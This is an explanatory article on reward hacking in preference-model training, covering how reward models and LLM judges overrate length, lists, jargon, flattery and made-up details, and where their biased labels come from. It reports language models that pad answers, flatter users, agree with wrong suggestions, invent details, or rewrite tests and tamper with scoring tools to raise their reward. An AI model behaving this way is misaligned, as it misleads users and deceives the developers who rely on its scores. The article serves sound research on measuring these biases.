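# Reward hacking and unreliable LLM judges caused by spurious cues in preference data

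## How preference models are built and used

A preference model takes two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use preference models in training and evaluation. In training, a preference model supplies the reward, a number the language model is trained to increase. In evaluation, it replaces human graders when developers want to know which of two language models gives better answers. People could do this work, but it would be slow and expensive, and a training run needs more judgments than a panel of raters could reasonably deliver.

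Preference models have often been found to give too much credit to the form of an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested preference models on answers rewritten to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority about 40% of the time. A language model trained with such a preference model can learn to pad its answers and flatter users, and an evaluation that relies on one can rank the wrong model first.

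Preference models came into language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a preference model that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits goals that are hard to specify, because most people can say which of two explanations they like better, even though hardly anyone can write down a rule for a good one.

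### From a rater's choice to a score

A rater might compare two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, an example prompt from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Answer A gives three benefits in a numbered list: a healthier heart, stronger bones and better mood. Answer B gives the same three in one plain sentence. If the rater picks A, the dataset gains a training pair made up of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The pair doesn't record why the rater chose A. The rater may have found the list easier to scan, or may have had no real preference and clicked on whichever answer came first.

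A reward model turns many thousands of such pairs into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a modified last layer, so that its output for a prompt and an answer is a single number, r. No rater ever supplies the correct number, so training needs a bridge from scores to choices. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

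P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give 73% because only the difference matters, so a reward of 1.5 can't be interpreted by itself.

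Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the recorded choices. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

This loss measures only how well the model predicts the raters' labels, so any feature that helps predict them lowers it, whether or not the feature makes an answer better. Suppose that raters picked the list in 60 of every 100 pairs where only one answer had a list, and that the reward model has not learned anything yet. Giving every answer the same score produces an average loss of 0.693 on those pairs. Adding a bonus of 0.41 to any answer with a list moves the prediction to 60% and lowers the loss to 0.673. The reduction is small but easy to achieve, because detecting a list is much easier than judging whether a claim about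 bone density is true.

The answers with lists may have won because they also tended to be better in substance. A reward model that measured substance perfectly could then predict the preferences without a bonus for lists. Real reward models measure substance imperfectly, so they can still give some of the bonus to the list itself.

### Reward in training, verdicts in evaluation

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This does not change the language model. If four answers score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, the user sees the fourth.

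Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a current version of the procedure in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a reward. The procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the answers with a positive result more probable and the others less probable.

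Because of the division, even a tiny bonus for a list pushes the policy towards lists as strongly as a large one would, when nothing else separates the rewards in a group. For example, if four answers are equally good and one earns the list bonus of 0.41, its normalised reward is about 1.7. It would still be about 1.7 if the bonus were 0.04.

Most accounts of RLHF add a brake. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for it, the policy π should

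maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, and π_ref is the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by the weight β. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that increase is 0.23 units of reward, which is less than the list bonus of 0.41, but at β = 0.5 it is 1.15, which exceeds the bonus. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation and leaves the policy freer to follow any errors in r.

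Some developers now omit the KL penalty on distance from the starting model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training runs without it on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards. Microsoft AI's published objective also has no KL term. It limits how far the policy can move in one update, which is a weaker restraint than a standing KL penalty.

The other use of preference models is evaluation, which often involves no training on comparisons. A developer gives a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, a question and two answers and asks it to pick the better one. (Some LLM judges grade one answer at a time instead.) Each verdict counts as 1 if model X's answer beats its rival's and 0 if it loses, and the average over many prompts is X's win rate. If X wins on 116 of 200 prompts, its win rate is 58%. Averaging reduces the effect of random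 mistakes, but not of a bias that all the verdicts share. If the judge favours lists and X writes more of them than its rival, adding prompts makes X's win rate more precise but leaves it inflated.

Some reward models now work much like LLM judges. Several laboratories train generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before they score. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. Like a conventional reward model, it learned partly from human comparisons.

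### Spurious cues and reward hacking

Surface cues are features of an answer's form or manner, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and a confident tone. A surface cue is spurious when it predicts preference labels without making the answer better.

Whether extra length improves an answer depends on the question. A twelve-week training plan needs to be long, and a reward model that ignored length would misjudge it. But two sentences may be enough to explain why exercise is healthy, and anything that only restates them is padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues object to rewarding length only where the extra words add no substance, and to rewarding lists where prose would work better. Padding can be hard to separate from substance even in a constructed example. Their padded answer about exercise is clearly worse prose than the original, but it also mentions thirty minutes a day and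 the stress hormone cortisol, which some readers would count as information.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising, or while lowering, the quality that the reward stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy, and write J for the average total reward that a policy earns under each. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

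J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from policy π to policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it misses some improvements but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner values these results at 1 and 2.

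Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Language models sample their words at random, so practically any learned reward for them is hackable in this sense, meaning that some change to the model's policy would raise the learned reward while lowering the true one. Whether training leads to such changes, and how far they go, is an empirical question.

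*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what developers observe. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour, on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Both formal definitions require true quality to fall, but everyday usage also covers a policy whose answers grow longer and score higher while their quality stays the same. Wang and colleagues distinguish such exploitation of surface features from cheating, in which a model rewrites the tests or tampers with the tools that score it.

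### The mix of rewards in 2026

Learned preferences are now one of three sources of reward. A checkable reward comes from a program that compares a final answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. A rubric-scored reward comes from a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM judge assesses each criterion and the training procedure combines the results into one number. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even checkable rewards often include an explicit term for putting the answer in the required format, alongside the term for correctness.

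NVIDIA applies the sources largely in sequence. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the first and main stage covers 21 training environments, from mathematics and code to safety and chat, with rubrics for some instruction-following tasks. The second stage covers software engineering, where tests determine whether a code change passes. RLHF comes last and uses a generative reward model trained on human comparisons. The same model is also used throughout the first stage, so human preference data influences training well before the RLHF stage.

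Other developers use different reward signals for different tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses task-specific verifiers for checkable prompts and, for the rest, a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) blends three signals in its general training stage. According to the paper, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, conventional reward models give a steady signal but have superficial patterns that a policy can more easily exploit, and generative reward models resist this better but give noisier scores. The developers also added answers by human experts as examples of style, because they had seen optimisation based only on model-generated answers drift towards verbose and formulaic text.

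Microsoft AI combines all three sources in its training for helpfulness and safety. It found that simply adding them up does not work, because the reward with the largest spread would dominate, however unimportant it was. For some prompts, it therefore ranks the rewards and uses a lower-ranked one only when all answers in the group tie on the higher-ranked ones. For others, an answer must first clear a threshold, and an unsafe answer gets the minimum reward whatever its other merits. The threshold is needed because unsafe answers can otherwise score well. In an internal audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy had scored 3 or more from the reward model, whose training data used a scale of 1 to 5. The company also reports that rubric feedback tends to make answers longer and increase their use of stylistic elements. It counters this partly with a checkable rule that sets an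 acceptable range of lengths for each context and penalises answers outside it.

Two reports abandon conventional reward models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable rewards alone, which was possible because every training prompt had a programmatic test of correctness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps checkable rewards for tasks that are easy to verify and drops scalar reward models for the others. For those tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, guided by rubrics and trained to judge as well as to write, with only a small set of human annotations. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust. But the same model writes and grades, and Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots.

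Reward hacking can occur even when rewards are based on explicit criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubric rewards. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the model better at meeting the listed criteria but, according to the judges without the rubric, worse at answering. Those judges' preference may also be unreliable if they favor surface cues.

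## Measuring how much preference models reward surface cues

Scores from ordinary answers can't show whether a reward model overrates length, because surface cues are correlated with substance and with each other. A long answer about exercise usually contains more facts than a short one and is more likely to have headings and lists. The correlation between length and reward mixes all these influences, and a statistician can adjust only for those that someone has measured.

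The alternative is to change the cue and keep the rest of the answer the same. A researcher takes one answer, produces a second version with more of the cue, and checks which version in this counterfactual pair the preference model favours. For example, if both versions give the same facts in the same order and the wordier one gets the higher score, the extra words are the most likely reason.

### Rewriting an answer twice

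Language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to change more than they were asked to. A model instructed to add jargon may also correct a typo or smooth an awkward sentence. If the reward model scores smoother text higher, comparing the rewrite with the original will misattribute the effect of the smoothing to the jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues deal with this by rewriting every answer twice, using a protocol that David Reber and colleagues developed called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). The first rewrite adds the cue to the original answer, and the second removes the cue from the first rewrite. The preference model then compares only the two rewrites.

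Suppose the original scores 1.0, jargon adds 0.3 and the rewriter's smoothing adds 0.2. The version with jargon scores 1.5, so comparing it with the original would put the effect of jargon at 0.5. The second rewrite removes the jargon but keeps the smoothing, so it scores 1.2. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.3, the true effect of jargon.

The correction works only for side effects that both rewrites share. If the first rewrite drops a fact, the fact is missing from both versions and the loss cancels out. If only the second drops it, the version without the cue scores lower than it should, which inflates the cue's measured effect.

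### Skew and miscalibration

Two rates summarise the results. For pair i, let xᵢ be the question, yᵢ⁺ the version with more of the cue and yᵢ⁻ the version with less. Write mᵢ = 1 if the model prefers yᵢ⁺ and mᵢ = 0 otherwise. For a reward model, mᵢ = 1 means that r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻). For an LLM judge, mᵢ comes straight from the verdict. Write hᵢ = 1 if most human raters prefer yᵢ⁺, and hᵢ = 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

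skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is whatever the human skew is, which can be far from 50% if the cue makes answers clearly better or worse. Five pairs that differ in padding show how the two rates can come apart:

| Pair | Human majority | Model X | Model Y |
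|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | padded | padded | plain |
| 2 | plain | padded | padded |
| 3 | plain | padded | plain |
| 4 | plain | plain | plain |
| 5 | plain | plain | plain |
| Skew | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Miscalibration rate | – | 40% | 40% |

Both models disagree with people on two pairs out of five. Model X disagrees because it overrates padding. Model Y picks the padded version as often as people do, but not on the same questions. Used as a reward, X would push a policy towards padding, while Y's mistakes would push it both towards and away from padding.

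### Five cues compared with human preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 pairs for each of their five cues. The questions for length, list structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. For flattery, which they call sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing because they considered vagueness a clear flaw in an answer to a scientific question. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

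Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs. The reward models were built on language models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, and all four were trained on version 0.2 of a collection that the company Skywork assembled from several preference datasets.

The reward models' average miscalibration rate, 39.4%, hides wide differences between cues. For structure the rate was only about 15%. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so this preference can't count as a bias on these questions. (The appendix prints the wrong instruction for taking structure out again: it repeats the one for removing flattery. If the experiment had used it, the two versions would have had much the same structure, and such a strong shared preference would be hard to explain.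 The slip is probably confined to the appendix.)

For jargon, the miscalibration rate exceeded 50%. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. A model that picked the jargon-heavy version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices held essentially no information about which version people liked.

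The gap was similar for length, where the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people did in 33.7%. With 100 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a gap of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reward models and LLM judges responded differently to flattery. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often, but the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. The flattery was mild, because the instruction for these rewrites had asked for agreement that was not over the top.

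Miscalibration was also above 50% for vagueness, but this result is harder to interpret. Under the rewriting instructions, one version touches on many aspects of a topic and the other explains a single aspect at about the same length, so the choice is between breadth and depth. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague version is also organised as a series of labelled topics, while the specific one is continuous prose. Since the reward models strongly favour structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for labels. The human judgments also came from different people than for the other four cues, which were judged by paid raters in the United States and Britain. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about.

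The paid raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by leaving out ties and three-way splits, then counting a pair as 1 if all three raters agreed and as two thirds if only two did. The lowest possible average is therefore 67%. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, which implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 16% and 22% of those pairs. Three people voting at random would be unanimous on 25%. The majority verdict on any one of these pairs is thus close to arbitrary, and even a preference model with perfectly human tastes would often disagree with it. Some of the measured miscalibration on these two cues must be noise in the human labels. The skew results are more reliable, because random votes pull the human skew towards 50% and so cannot explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

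The study covers single, mostly short questions in English, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites. Flattery may work differently over a long conversation. The four reward models also share training data, so a quirk in that data would appear in all of them, and using four adds less breadth than it seems to.

Those reward models are no longer the best available, either. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, has easy, normal and hard levels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists hard-level scores of 49.3 and 42.1 out of 100 for two of the four models, and 86.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B for short), from Skywork's next series. Researchers have since often tested Skywork-V2-8B for bias.

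### Questions with a known right answer

Noisy human verdicts matter less when a question has a correct answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built most of their tests from school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using correctness in place of the majority human verdict. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, two smaller or differently built models from the same series, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant reward model built on the language model DeBERTa. The table gives their results for hedging, agreement with the user and length.

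| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | Picks a correct solution of ordinary length over a wrong one | Picks a padded correct solution over a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 84.9% | 71.0% |
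| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The hedging test compares an answer stated flatly with the same answer after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". A good reward model may prefer the flat version of a correct answer, since the doubt adds nothing. But it should score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a flat wrong one. When Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, Skywork-V2-8B picked the hedged correct answer over the flat wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

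The models usually did not score a wrong answer higher for expressing doubt. On the same mathematics questions, Skywork-V2-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the flat one in just 0.7% of cases. The one clear exception was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged version of wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time.

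In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on the questions it ranks correctly and low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the preferred confidence and the correctness of the model's ranking ranged from 0.001 for the DeBERTa model to 0.350 for Skywork-V2-8B, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained on these reward models would therefore have only a weak incentive to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

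#### Agreeing with a mistaken user

For the test of agreement, the researchers added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong option, the models switched to it on 23.7% to 63.3% of these questions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery by rewriting answers to change their tone. Here, the reward model gives its top score to a false statement because the user believes it. This difference may explain why reward models could look no more sycophantic than people in one study and fail badly in the other.

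Some of the DeBERTa model's switching is probably due to instability rather than deference to the user. When the user suggested the correct option, which the model had already picked, it kept that option only 60.2% of the time. Deference is clearer in the Allen Institute's model, which picked the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time when it was correct and 58.3% of the time when it was wrong.

#### Newer models that penalise length

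To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues collected correct and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often at either length.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but chose the correct one 83.7% of the time after padding, so it was evidently responding to the number of words. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so padding alone often made it prefer a wrong solution. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and suggest that they overcorrected. A small part of the fall may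 be justified, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the expansions could have introduced mistakes.

Correlation is a poor guide to how much these same models reward length. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model must score a good answer above several worse ones, all five models tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.37 for the Allen Institute's model. Yet the padded solutions show that this model already lowers its reward for extra words, so anyone who relied on the correlation alone would wrongly conclude that it overrates length and might add a length penalty.

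#### Position and familiar style

Reward models usually score one answer at a time, so the order of two answers can't affect their scores, as it can with LLM judges. Their scores can still depend on where the correct option appears in a list within the question. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. They summarise the effect as 2 to 28%. In their detailed results, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranges from 0.8 points for Skywork-V2-8B on general knowledge to 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on mathematics. The DeBERTa model favoured the last position, while the newer models favoured the first position over the last.

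Their final test looks for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For a language model m, they compute the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They subtract from this the median of the same quantity over nine other language models. A positive result means the text is more typical of m than of the others. They then correlate this number with the reward over 4,800 answers to prompts from real users. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models.

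Those figures suggest that a policy could earn a little extra reward for sounding like a model the reward model favours. But this test has no counterfactual pairs, so the correlations don't establish a style bias. If one language model tends to write better answers, even a fair reward model would favour text that resembles that model's output.

### Finding cues that nobody has suspected

All these tests start with a cue that a researcher already had in mind. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to suggest the cues instead. The model reads a batch of answers with their rewards and proposes features that seem to go with high scores. Other language models then write each answer with and without the proposed feature, so both versions in each counterfactual pair have passed through a rewriter.

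The search measures each feature A in two ways. R(A) is the average rise in reward when the feature is present. J(A) is how often an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model scores it higher on average but the judge more often prefers the version without it. The search keeps the features that do best on both measures, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats.

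Applied to Skywork-V2-8B, the search ended up somewhere that few people would have thought to look. One of the sampled answers to questions about politics happened to contain a typo, and this set off the following chain:

| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
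| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two ideas were that the reward model favoured errors and repetitions, but it penalised both. Variations on these ideas led to redundant spaces, which it rewarded. It did so on most, but not all, topics where users wanted conversational text. A policy may never discover that extra spaces are rewarded, because ordinary language models hardly ever write triple spaces.

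On questions about invented events, the search also produced the hypothesis that the reward model favours a short quotation from a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then tested a broader feature of their own, specific but made-up details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 93% chance that raters prefer the fabricated version, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6% of pairs. This error is more worrying for training because language models readily produce invented details, unlike triple spaces, so a policy would have ample opportunity to learn from it.

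The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten of the 17 held up on new questions. Some preferences depended on the topic. In a check on known formatting cues, Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an average over many kinds of question can hide a strong bias on one kind.

The search misses any cue that the reward model and the judge both overrate, because such a cue has J(A) above 0.5 and so doesn't count as a bias. Flattery is an obvious candidate, because the older LLM judges strongly favoured it in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Human raters could catch these shared errors, but the search needs so many comparisons that paying people to make them would be expensive.

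#### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to name the features behind a reward model's choices. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, the explainer proposes features that might explain the difference. A second language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it. The explainer trains on these proposals, with those that pass as preferred examples and those that fail as rejected ones.

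The two-way check offers some protection against the rewriter's side effects. Suppose again that smoothing raises the score by 0.2, and that the proposed feature has no effect. Rewriting one answer to add the feature raises its score by 0.2, as it might if the feature mattered. But rewriting the other answer to remove the feature also raises its score by 0.2. The proposal fails because removing the feature should lower the score.

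The trained explainers' proposals passed both halves of the test 38 to 48% of the time across three reward models, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Even the best explainer's proposals failed more than half the time, so an explanation of a reward model's score should be tested by intervention before anyone relies on it, however plausible it sounds.

Using 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspect cues: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, straying into related topics, decisive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. For instance, a more polished version of "You can expect around 70% accuracy" is "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

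The cue of precise uncertainty is worded differently from the hedges, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. Fein and colleagues added an admission of doubt, whereas the example from He and colleagues adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that nothing in the question supports. A reward model could well penalise the admission and reward the invented number. The six cues are still only suspected of being spurious, because language models, not people, classified them as having little to do with quality.

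#### Cues inside the benchmark

Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that it favoured triple spaces and fabricated details. A high score on the benchmark evidently doesn't rule out such biases, and surface cues may even help a model earn one. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the benchmark itself for features that predict which answers are labelled as better. A language model proposes each feature as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check on the number of list items. The procedure runs the code on all the examples, tests whether the result is associated with the label, and keeps only associations that reappear in held-out data.

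Five of the benchmark's six parts contained such features. In the Focus part, rejected answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, so a reward model could gain points just by marking down text with those traits. The main feature was headings in Factuality and a teacher-like opening in Mathematics. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features qualified.

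A feature can predict a label without being spurious. The strongest association was in Safety, where apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a reward model that favours refusals there may be scoring responses correctly. It would be relying on a spurious cue only if it rewarded the apology itself, for example by scoring an apologetic refusal above an equally firm one without the apology.

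A reward model may also ignore a cue in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava found an example of this in two older text classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, to which they applied their full method, including counterfactual edits. In the training data, the odds of a particular label were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Removing this combination of words had no reliable effect on either classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run the corresponding test on any reward model, so it is still unknown which cues in RewardBench 2 help models score well on it.

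## Tracing the biases to human labels, machine labels and base models

The usual explanation for a biased reward model is that human raters like lists or confident answers a little too much, and the model learns this bias from their choices. The bias could also come from other models, which label many preference datasets and may have surface biases of their own. A third possible source is the base model, the existing language model from which developers build the reward model, which may be biased before training on comparisons begins.

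### An imbalance in the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the human source of the biases in the Skywork data used to train their four reward models. They checked both answers in 2,500 pairs for the five cues, measuring length by token count and using GPT-4o to detect lists, jargon and vagueness. Among pairs in which only one answer had the cue, the structured answer won 65.5% and the answer with jargon won 54.4%.

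They then computed three correlations for each cue, each between the difference in the cue across two answers and which answer won. A positive value means the answer with more of the cue tends to win.

| Correlation | Pairs | Whose choices |
|---|---|---|
| r_human | Counterfactual pairs | The study's human raters |
| r_model | Counterfactual pairs | A reward model |
| r_train | The 2,500 training pairs | The labels in the Skywork data |

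Averaged over the cues, r_human was −0.12 and r_model was +0.36. People tended slightly to reject the version with more of the cue, while the model tended to choose it, so the averages don't show the model amplifying a human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the two numbers and ignores their opposite signs.

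Even the sizes of the biases are hard to compare, because people's choices are noisy, while a reward model always favors the response it scores higher. Suppose raters pick the list in 65.5% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when a list earns a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A reward model with this bonus predicts the raters as well as any model could, yet it scores the list higher in every such pair, so its skew would be 100% even though it doesn't exaggerate the raters' preference.

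The third correlation links only some of the biases to the training labels. It was positive for structure and jargon, as the win rates imply, but the reward models agreed with people most on structure, and the imbalance for jargon is small. For length, vagueness and flattery, r_train was close to r_human. People mostly rejected the longer version in the counterfactual pairs, so r_human for length should be negative, and the training labels can hardly have favoured length either. The reward models still chose the longer version more than half the time.

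None of this is a causal test. An answer with a list may also be more accurate, and the analysis did not retrain any model on data without the imbalance. Two of the four reward models, both from a series called GRM, had probably also learned from other data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama and Gemma models in that series were trained on Skywork's pairs and about 632,000 pairs from other open datasets.

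### Who labelled the pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels in the Skywork data human, but most of them came from models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, give the origin of the labels in the first version of the collection:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
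| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People, according to the list |

The entry for WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts with answers that refuse or comply, is misleading. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildGuard* that GPT-4 labelled the model-written answers in the training portion, and that people checked a sample of 500 items. The human labels agreed with GPT-4's on 82 to 95% of these, depending on the question. People labelled the separate test portion, but Skywork used only the training portion. Skywork then created the preferences with a rule that favours refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones.

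The remaining source is HelpSteer2, whose human raters scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The answer with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred one. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, which omits about 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark. HelpSteer2 makes up about 9% of that version, so a random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain about 230 based on human ratings, too few to support a claim about human taste.

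The 65.5% figure for structure therefore depends mainly on ArmoRM. A language model wrote five answers to each Magpie prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A cue that ArmoRM overrates is more likely to differ between these two answers than between two chosen at random. Liu and colleagues suspected one bias because ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to those from 70-billion-parameter versions. To compensate, they subtracted up to 0.1 from the scores when selecting pairs.

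Lists themselves may not raise ArmoRM's scores, though. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pairs of answers that differed in one format feature, which had been removed from one of the two, with 200 pairs per feature. ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs but the version with a list higher in only 50.5%, counting ties as half. If lists don't raise its scores, the structured answers in the Skywork data probably won because they also had something else that ArmoRM rewards, such as better content or bold headings.

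A reward model learns from somebody's judgments, so ArmoRM may still indirectly pass on some human preferences. Machine labelling is also common outside Skywork. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the annotations in another widely used dataset of 700,000 pairs.

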